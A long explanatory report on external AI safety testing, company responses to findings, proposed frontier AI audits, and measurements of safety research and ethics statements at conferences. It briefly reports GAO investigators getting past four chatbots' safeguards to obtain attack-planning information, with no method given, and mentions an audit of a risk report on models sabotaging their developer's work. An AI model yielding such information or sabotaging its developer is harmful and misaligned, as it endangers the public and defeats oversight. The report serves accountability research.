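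They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A new safeguard announced without reference to the finding would not count. The researchers found no qualifying response for 154 of the findings.

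Governments also did little with the findings. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. The 19% isn't directly comparable with the 14% of findings that drew a company response, because the denominators differ. Companies also had to make a specific mitigation to be counted, which is more demanding than most forms of policy uptake.

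### Do companies fix problems without saying so?

The study measures accountable response, which outsiders can see and trace to a finding. A company may fix a problem and say nothing, or announce the fix without crediting the finder, so we can't conclude that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems outsiders found. Casper and his co-authors conclude only that there is little public evidence of companies responding consistently in a way that others can attribute and verify.

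Other research suggests that many flaws do fade without an announcement. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results to estimate how much of each original effect remained. They classified 22 findings (44%) as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the effect was left, and another 17 as weakened. Eight persisted and three had become stronger.

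If the 154 unanswered findings in the Belfer Center study had expired at the same rate, about 68 would have largely disappeared. That would leave 86 of the original 179, or just under half, with neither a documented response nor an undocumented fix. This is only an illustration, and it probably overstates the companies' progress on safety, because many of the expired findings in Queen and Zou were mistakes that better models stop making anyway, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) is closer to what safety frameworks cover, and it had weakened but not expired.

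An unannounced fix is also less useful than a public one. The tester can't easily check it, and customers still using an older model may not know they have the problem. Other developers, whose models may have the same flaw, learn nothing from the fix.

The true response rate could also be lower than 14%, because the Belfer Center's definition requires the company to document a mitigation but not to prove that it works. A company could add a filter, credit the researchers who found the problem, and leave the model just as vulnerable to a slightly different prompt. On the other hand, the figure may understate how often companies eventually respond, since they had much less time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 than to those from 2023.

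### When companies reply, and when models change

Sometimes a company has good grounds for disputing a finding. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators got around the safeguards on all four in under 12 hours of testing and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack.

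All four developers replied in writing and described their work to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic added that the tests were done at a single point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance, and could not be used to compare platforms. The GAO agreed. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers, and asked where the details in the plans had come from. The GAO pointed to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately given usable information.

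The Belfer Center's definition of a response excludes even a convincing argument that a finding was wrong. Some of the 154 findings may have needed such a rebuttal, or a better test, more than a new safeguard. The GAO sensibly left platform names out of its detailed findings and withheld its methods for bypassing the safeguards, but as a result outsiders can't check whether a particular company fixed a particular problem.

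Outside testing has led to changes in some documented cases. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers fixed them before release. The Belfer Center's sample of 1,120 would not include such a finding if neither the tester nor the developer had published it, so the sample may miss some of the most effective testing.

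In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well on some jailbreaking tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, each company said that the model it released after the tests had improved. The other company's findings may not have caused the improvement, since developers try to improve every new model.

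A review can also change what a company discloses to the reviewer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* re-examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, using results from the company's internal monitoring and details of a staff survey. For the first review, Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shown METR five passages redacted from the public version. These disclosures gave METR more information than the published report did, though they did not change a model.

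### Why companies limit access

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside testing "where appropriate" and says such testing can confirm a company's safety claims, add an independent method, and supply expertise the company lacks. In this description, outsiders support a risk assessment that the company's own staff carry out, which is a more limited role than an auditor's because the company decides when it needs help.

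OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives similar reasons for inviting outsiders, and adds that they can protect against blind spots and make risks more transparent. Companies also have a technical reason to stay involved. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots that answer a user's question. Newer models also use tools and carry out long tasks, and a tester who sets up the surrounding software badly may underestimate what they can do. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for the GPT-5.6 Sol test. Such help can make a test more accurate, but it also gives the company some influence over the test conditions.

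In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside assessors to examine its internal models and safety features. One of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms come from Apollo's own announcement.

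Security and intellectual property are good reasons to limit who sees which documents, but weaker reasons to let a company choose whom an assessor interviews. Employees could explain how the company decided that a model was safe to release without revealing technical secrets.

Companies can also protect secrets without excluding auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already share confidential information with financial auditors, possible buyers, and penetration testers (security specialists hired to break into their systems).

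Outsiders without a contract get much less access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that testing was voluntary and at companies' discretion, and that evaluators with no existing relationship with a company had limited access. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) has reported that some companies suspend researchers who report flaws.

### What auditors can do in other industries

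Society relies on outside scrutiny of drugs, aircraft, nuclear plants and company accounts, and in most of these industries the scrutiny happens whether or not a company invites it. After a product called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937, the United States began requiring drug companies to get approval before selling a new medicine. After thalidomide harmed patients between 1957 and 1961, it also required them to show that a drug worked. In aviation, designs need approval before use, incident reporting is mandatory, and criminal liability applies in some cases. Nuclear operators use structured methods to look for and manage hazards throughout a plant's life. In finance, independent auditors routinely examine confidential records and publish conclusions that investors can use.

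Brundage and colleagues see failures to avoid in these industries as well as practices to copy. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. The paper uses Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed despite having auditors, to illustrate what can go wrong when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. That last warning applies strongly to AI because evaluators have only a handful of frontier developers to work with.

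The Belfer Center researchers also compared AI evaluation with evaluation in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. AI evaluators have no general right of access. NPR reported in October 2026 that no law required outside evaluations of AI models, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommended them. Companies that give access use individual, confidential contracts, so an evaluator who asks for more time can't point to a standard the company must meet.

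A duty to respond would require the company to tell the evaluator, within a set time, whether it accepted a finding and what it would do. The company could still reject bad research. Anthropic's objections to the GAO tests, for example, would be an acceptable response, and the GAO agreed with them, which gave readers a better idea of what the tests had shown. Such a duty would also remove much of the uncertainty in the 86% figure, which arises because a company that says nothing may still have fixed the problem.

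Verification means someone other than the company checks the repair. A penetration tester, for example, can work with a client to fix weaknesses and then attack the system again. In AI, the evaluator may have lost access by the time the company makes a change. Follow-up is a longer commitment, because a repair that works on one version of a model can stop working on the next. Brundage and colleagues describe current outside assessments as one-off snapshots, and note that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

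### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and to compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. The auditors would examine the whole company, not just a model it is about to release. A model can cause harm while only employees are using it, and a good test result is little evidence that managers would delay a release after a bad result.

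The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit:

| Level | What it involves | When it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Recommended starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller look at company-wide risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
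| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The paper describes METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report as one of the first audits at AAL-1. That report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Most outside testing falls short of even AAL-1, since most evaluators get only the access ordinary users have. Audit conclusions would also lapse once their assumptions no longer held, so a company couldn't keep citing a favourable report after substantially changing the model.

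To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. Boards and executives would receive the full report, with a summary or redacted version for the public. The paper also recommends that a non-profit body, under government oversight, set standards for auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones.

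Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain business from such a system, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Casper, who led the Belfer Center study, is also an author, so the two sources are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker support for formal oversight.

Getting companies to agree to audits is the harder problem. Audits cost money, and if only the more careful developers pay for them, their rivals gain an advantage. Brundage and his co-authors hope that insurers will offer better terms to audited companies and that governments will require audits when they buy AI systems, both of which could make audits more common. But a company that sells little to governments and can do without the insurance would still have little reason to agree to an audit, and the companies most likely to refuse may be the ones that most need auditing.

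## How much safety research companies and universities publish

Publication records are easier to check than most company claims because the papers are public and anyone can repeat the count. They also cover universities, which have made few promises specific enough to score. Researchers choose a collection of papers, define safety research, and sort the papers by keyword, by citation or with a language model that reads titles and abstracts. The definition can greatly change the result. Safety's share of papers at the same three conferences has grown 25-fold since 2019 by one count, but has barely changed by another that uses a broader definition.

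### Safety papers at three leading conferences

In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The safety category covered work on frontier AI and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Papers on truthfulness, fairness, or the reliability of more ordinary systems went into other categories. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety category.

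| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place, so its papers are not included. This probably affects the number of safety papers more than their share, since safety has made up a similar share of papers at all three conferences.

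The size of the 25-fold increase is uncertain because it is measured from only nine papers in 2019. If the language model wrongly labelled one paper in 300 as safety research, that error alone would account for all nine. The same error rate would add only about 40 papers to the 2026 count, too few to explain the rise.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found a similar rise across ten conferences, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. This suggests that the rise doesn't depend on one team's instructions to one model. The check is only partly independent, though, because the study also used a language model and a definition centred on highly capable systems, and 59% of its 69,290 papers came from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

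The 2026 classification also gave each safety paper a single subject:

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 657 |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 |
| Red teaming | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 |
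| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Monitoring | 53 |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 45 |
| Scheming and deception by models | 34 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misbehaving model could do) | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave so that researchers can study them) | 5 |
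| Biological risk | 3 |
| AI welfare | 2 |

These are technical conferences, so the 26 papers on policy are a poor guide to how much policy research exists. The low count of three papers on biological risk is more surprising, because companies' safety frameworks treat help with biological weapons as one of the main dangers. Some of the 55 papers on dangerous capabilities may also deal with biology, and researchers may keep detailed results private to avoid helping an attacker. The classification also doesn't cover preprints, workshop papers, company reports or blog posts, and much other safety research appears only there.

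### Who is behind the growth?

The same researchers compiled a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and looked for them in the papers' author affiliations and acknowledgements. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a tie to a group on the list. The researchers could retrieve 954 of the 999 papers from 2026, and 150 of those 954 (16%) had such a tie.

The fall from 56% to 16% means little by itself, because there were only nine papers in 2019 and each made up 11 percentage points. The absolute numbers are better evidence. Papers with a tie rose from 5 to 150, and papers without one rose from 4 to 804, so about 85% of the growth came from outside the tracked groups. Hiring at dedicated safety organisations can hardly explain the growth. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people working at technical safety organisations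 grew by 21% a year, while safety papers at the three conferences nearly doubled each year between 2020 and 2025.

This is fairly strong evidence that safety research has spread into mainstream machine learning, but it doesn't show that 804 papers came from university researchers who took up the subject on their own. The researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%, but the correction doesn't cover groups missing from the list, which could include companies, government funders and new safety organisations.

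Researchers in China may account for many of the untracked papers, since the organisations that appear most often are all North American or British. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 812 papers on "responsible AI" from China at six conferences in 2025, and 394 from the United States. In 2024, the United States had 788 and China had 322.

Among the tracked groups, MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led the most papers (48), followed by the Montreal research institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Companies contributed to many more papers than they led. Google DeepMind had an author on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The classification method made non-corporate groups more likely than companies to be counted as leaders, which probably exaggerates Mila's position.

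### Why other counts give such different shares

*The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or roughly 2% of all AI research. This is much lower than the conference classification's 8.3% for 2026, but the difference doesn't show that safety's share quadrupled, because ETO's figure covers all AI research and the other covers only conference papers.

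The two figures can't show a trend, partly because they use different definitions. ETO counts any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real conditions. This includes work on bias, explainability and the robustness of ordinary systems, but excludes most work on privacy and public policy. A short impact assessment isn't enough for an article to qualify. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO used their labels to develop an automatic classifier for the rest.

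ETO's share is below 8.3% despite such a broad definition, probably because it is a share of all AI articles with an English title or abstract, including a great deal of applied work. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, about a tenth of English-language AI research from 2019 to 2024 was on uses in medicine. Few of those articles would have been submitted to NeurIPS.

ETO's 2% is also an average over six years, whereas the 8.3% is for a single year. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers a later period, 2018–2023, and counts about 45,000 safety articles. Safety research grew by 312% over those years, but its share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole grew too.

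The national figures on ETO's *AI safety* page imply about 56,000 safety articles for 2019–2024, which would be a little under 3% of the total suggested by its medical figures. This calculation is rough, and ETO has revised its underlying data, so the percentage isn't good evidence of an increase.

Stanford HAI's count is closer to the conference classification because it covers the same three conferences, plus three others. Stanford HAI searches for keywords related to responsible AI, which includes privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. The number of matching papers rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. At the general conferences, however, they made up about 8% of all papers in 2025, a share Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019.

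The two counts are hard to reconcile. Stanford HAI's percentages imply roughly 950 responsible AI papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025, only about 200 more than the classification found for frontier safety alone. Those 200 would have to cover fairness, privacy and ordinary explainability. Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers also rose by only 23% that year, while the classification's count of safety papers doubled. Stanford HAI's keywords probably miss many newer papers, which may discuss jailbreaks or the inner workings of a model without using the expected terms.

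The flat total may partly reflect a real trend, though. In Stanford HAI's count, the number of papers on fairness and bias grew by 13% in 2025, while the number of all papers accepted at the three conferences grew by 38%. Silva and Oduro likewise found that safety had overtaken ethics. Safety may therefore have gained attention partly at the expense of other research on the harms of AI.

### What companies and universities study

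*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight subjects.

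Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, it counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis, the universities published about 438 safety papers, compared with the companies' 255. But safety was a slightly larger share of the companies' output, at 16% compared with 12% for the universities.

That difference is too small to show that companies care more about safety. The researchers added papers and research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own websites but relied on a public database for everyone else. Their definition of safety research also includes performance benchmarking, so a paper that measures a model's capabilities could count. Companies publish many such papers for commercial reasons.

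Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before a model's release. Universities did most of the influential work on ethics and bias. The companies' work also influenced other researchers more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

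Both groups published little about problems that arise once people are using AI. The researchers searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to eight such areas, again dividing credit between institutions:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
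| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and excessive agreement with users | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these areas made up about 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, even though families had already sued Character.ai over harm to teenagers. Only four papers in the collection were about moderation and filtering, which companies use every day to block harmful requests and answers.

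These figures are approximate because they depend on the search terms. The terms for medicine were hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. But only 26% of the medical papers it found counted as safety research, and many of the others may have had nothing to do with risk. Still, a better search would have to find many more papers for these subjects to look well covered.

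A likely reason for the gap is that companies hold the records of how people use their models. University researchers can test a chatbot themselves, but they can't see its conversations with other users. Companies can, but publishing what they find could help people sue them. In a peer-reviewed version of the study, published in 2026, Strauss and colleagues also blame the companies' concern with existential risk. This is plausible, but counting the subjects studied can't show why researchers chose them.

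Silva and Oduro found a similar division in conference papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The gap is partly a result of their method, which assigned each paper to only one category and counted discrimination as ethics. Silva and Oduro would reply that they took this division from the field and object to it.

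### Is safety a growing share of company research?

Strauss and colleagues give a single share for the whole period. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to estimate how the share had changed at three companies. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used a language model to classify each by its title as about safety or not. In January 2026 he reported that the share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

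The result for Anthropic surprised Finke, given the company's reputation. A reader pointed out that his count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. This omission may explain the result. Google DeepMind's share is also hard to compare with the others because the company publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers the percentage. Finke noted that the margins of error for the three companies overlapped or nearly did. His count is therefore weak evidence of a change at any of them.

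### From papers to norms

The rising share of safety papers shows that more researchers are working on safety, but a safety norm would also affect researchers who work on other subjects. About 92% of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026 were not safety papers, and the classification doesn't show whether their authors considered how someone might misuse the work. Impact statements come closer to measuring that. The growth does suggest that safety has become a respectable subject, since these conferences reject most submissions and now accept hundreds of safety papers a year.

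Some of the growth may come from relabelling. The 2026 classification applied one definition to every year, but its safety category was for frontier AI. Someone who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2019 might have been counted under reliability, then under safety after moving to chatbots. The language model was given only titles and abstracts, so an author's choice to mention alignment or safety in the abstract could also affect how a paper was classified. Checking a sample of full papers from both periods would show how much this matters.

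Fashion probably explains part of the increase too. The share jumped from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, soon after ChatGPT had made language models the most prominent subject in AI. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by following citations. Its author believes that most of them exist to advance academic careers, though this is one person's opinion. If it is right, it would mean that universities now reward safety research, which is a change in what the profession values. The change would last only if researchers continued this work after funders and employers had turned to other subjects.

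Few of these safety papers seem to have depended on a charity's grant for the research itself. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder but only about 5% of the total. Acknowledgements can miss earlier support, such as a grant that paid for a student's training long before the student wrote a paper. The tracked funders also leave out most government money.

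For companies, the largest problem is the work they don't publish. Stanford HAI reports that companies make over 90% of notable AI models and increasingly withhold details of how they train the most capable ones. If a company publishes 100 papers a year, ten of them on safety, and then stops publishing 50 of the others to keep them from competitors, safety's share doubles to 20% although the company is doing no more safety research. The share can also fall without any drop in safety research, if safety researchers find it harder to get permission to publish.

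Strauss and colleagues found fewer publications in 2024 than in 2023 at several institutions, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, perhaps for competitive reasons. Across industry as a whole, however, AI preprints written entirely by company researchers increased by 56% between those years, according to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). The companies with the most capable models may therefore be becoming more secretive while others publish more.

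Publication counts can also change because researchers move between universities and companies. Strauss and colleagues say that academics do this constantly, but they did not measure how many. If a Berkeley researcher who wrote four safety papers a year joins a company that lets her publish one, the university's annual count falls by four and the company's rises by one, even if neither has changed its attitude to safety. To separate the effect of such moves from changes in priorities, a study would have to track individual authors as they change employers.

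## Ethics statements, review and release decisions in university research

Counts of safety papers don't show how researchers doing ordinary AI work respond when asked how it could cause harm. They may be asked when they apply for funding, when their university reviews the study, when they submit the paper, during peer review, and when they decide whether to release the code, data or model. Usually they only have to write an answer, and few of the people who read it can stop the work. Researchers also usually decide for themselves whether to release a model, which is the decision that matters most for misuse.

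### Funding and institutional review

Large public funders already ask applicants about the effects of their research. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) discusses the requirements of the US National Science Foundation, UK Research and Innovation, and the European Commission's Horizon 2020 programme. Their criteria mostly refer to public benefit and the needs of society, so applicants have little reason to mention harm. Asking directly about risk doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment, a British funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, required applicants to submit a risk register with their nanoscience research proposals. Very few registers covered environmental effects, and none covered future effects on society.

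University ethics committees look mainly for harm to the people taking part in a study. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve research on human subjects before researchers collect any data. The system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which doctors withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men. An IRB therefore checks, for example, whether participants have consented and whether their data is secure.

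*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains why most AI research falls outside this system. The rules cover research about people, so IRBs such as Stanford's don't treat a study of an algorithm as human-subjects research, even if the algorithm may later help decide who gets a loan. Federal rules also tell IRBs not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" when they assess a study's risks.

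Suppose a team trains a model to recognise faces in crowds. An IRB might ask whether volunteers agreed to let the team use their photographs, but it would not normally ask whether a police state could use the model to find dissidents. If the team uses a public collection of photographs instead of recruiting volunteers, the IRB may not review the project.

One can reasonably argue that IRBs should stay out of such questions, because they could hold up harmless research over consequences that nobody can predict. But someone else would then have to raise those questions. Microsoft has had a research ethics programme since 2013 that also considers effects on communities and societies, an approach that Bernstein and colleagues call rare.

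### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review requires applicants for certain AI grants to describe their project's risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. Applicants must also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The organisers added this second requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

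The funding programme first selects proposals on merit. At least two faculty members from a review panel then read each one, including one from the project's broad field and one with a complementary perspective. The panel can approve the proposal, ask the researchers to respond to its concerns, or in rare cases recommend rejection. The programme releases no money until the review is over, but it makes the final decision.

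In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The panel aimed to improve projects, so the lack of rejections isn't necessarily a sign of weakness. But the first year gives no evidence of what the funding programme would do if it wanted to fund a project that the panel opposed.

One team wanted to measure stress at work with sensors. The team acknowledged that oppressive employers or governments could use the technology for surveillance, but offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The researchers replied with plans to protect their own data, but these plans did not address what might happen after someone commercialised the technology. The researchers eventually promised to explain the privacy features and why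 they mattered in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted. Readers can check whether the researchers keep that promise, but a company that copies the sensor can still leave the features out.

For 26 of the 35 small proposals, the panel raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on these projects, and 23 replied. Of those, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if they had to.

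The effects reported in interviews were more modest. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four named a specific change they had made, including one who had reorganised the research around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected some influence later.

Staff outside the review and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which makes the answers easier to trust. But the study had no comparison group and no record of what the researchers thought beforehand, and a few of them had applied to the programme because of the review. Measuring the effect of the review would require comparing similar projects with and without it.

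In *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, Waeiss, Huang and colleagues (2024) draw on five years of running the review as a condition of Stanford HAI grants and urge the NSF to promote similar reflection. Five years as a grant condition is better evidence of adoption than a pilot, although researchers who dislike the review can look for funding elsewhere.

### NeurIPS before and after 2021

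NeurIPS changed its rules on impact statements after one year, which created something close to a natural experiment. In 2020 the conference required every paper to discuss its broader impact, good and bad. In 2021 it encouraged authors to discuss negative effects but did not require it, and introduced a checklist with examples of harms and ways to reduce them.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. Researchers effectively opted out in 185 papers (10%), for example by writing "not applicable", which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory papers and 1% in papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Universities and companies had similar rates, at 11% of papers with only academic authors and 7% of papers with only company authors. The difference depends on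 just eight company papers.

Complying took little effort. The median statement was 138 words, although the one in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 was 4,337. Authors also preferred to write about benefits. The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This crude measure may understate the preference, since a sentence denying any negative effects still contains the word "negative".

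After the conference dropped the requirement, most authors stopped writing statements. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues) found them in 768 of the papers accepted in 2021, or 32.9%, down from 90% a year earlier. Many authors had probably written a statement only because they had to, and one year of the requirement did not establish a norm that lasted without it.

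The true fall may be smaller, because Liu and colleagues used software that searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and would miss discussions that used other words. They read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion of societal impact. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be 20%, but even that would raise the 2021 share only to about 46%. NeurIPS also changed several things at once. It asked only about harms instead of both harms and benefits, and some authors may have thought that answering the checklist was enough.

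### What authors wrote, and what they avoided

Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021. Authors often attributed possible harm to other people. They discussed malicious users, such as people who make deepfakes, in 33 statements (14%) and warned about using the method in the wrong setting or for the wrong task in 41 (18%).

These warnings can be accurate, because authors have little control over a general method once they publish it. Someone who foresees a misuse can often suggest a precaution, but only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five (2%) described one that the authors had put into practice.

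Other authors avoided the question by writing, in 18 statements (8%), that theoretical work had no effect on society. NeurIPS had asked about harms, but authors discussed benefits in 84 statements (36%), usually alongside the harms. They claimed in only two statements that the benefits would outweigh the harms. Authors repeatedly named the same few harms, especially deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, which suggests that many chose a familiar example instead of working out what their own method could do.

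### Can ethics reviewers block a paper?

NeurIPS also began ethics reviews in 2020, in which specialists in ethics examined papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. From 2021 the conference could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, made the decision after considering the technical and ethics reviews. In rare cases the chair accepted a paper on condition that its authors act on the ethics comments. Otherwise nobody checked before acceptance whether the authors had acted on the comments.

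NeurIPS's public ethics reviews from 2021 cover 50 papers. Another 215 papers had confidential ethics reviews, and NeurIPS rejected all of them, so it rejected at least 81% of the papers that went through ethics review. These figures don't show that an ethics review made rejection more likely, because NeurIPS rejects about four in five papers anyway. In 2020, it accepted 1,898 of more than 9,000 submissions.

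Under the current NeurIPS rules, ethics reviewers cannot block a paper. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main programme committee as the only body that decides on acceptance. Ethics reviewers tell the committee about risks and recommend changes. The committee may reject a paper that has grossly violated the code of ethics, but it does so rarely, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

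ICML adapted its rules from those of NeurIPS. Its *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications. Reviewers can flag concerns about issues such as discrimination, privacy and weapons, but the rules give ethics reviewers no explicit power to reject a paper. ICML treats suspected fraud and plagiarism more seriously and sends these cases straight to the programme chairs.

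The rules also excuse authors from fully addressing speculative or unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. This is sensible for a theorem about optimisation. But a better way to train language models is also a general-purpose method, and its worst misuse may involve a model that nobody has built yet. The rules therefore suit the risks of a hiring algorithm better than those of frontier models.

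### Checklists and optional pages at other conferences

EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, published the Responsible NLP Checklists for the papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, used a language model to extract 73,922 answers from 3,214 of these checklists, which have 23 questions each. They checked 71 papers by hand and found three errors.

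Their main finding is that 53% of authors dismissed the possible risks or social effects of their work. "Dismissed" seems too strong. Authors use the checklist to report whether they discussed any potential risks, and someone who answers "no" isn't necessarily claiming that there are none. Many also seem to have answered "not applicable", because the analysis of "no" answers in the main track includes only 223 for this question, about 12% of the papers. It is safer to conclude that about half the authors did not report discussing risks.

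Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. Some authors answered that they had not used or created any code, datasets or models, but then answered that they had documented them. Jinnath and Zhao found at least one such contradiction in 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), although their abstract gives 6%. In Findings, a second track for papers with narrower contributions, the rate was 18.1%.

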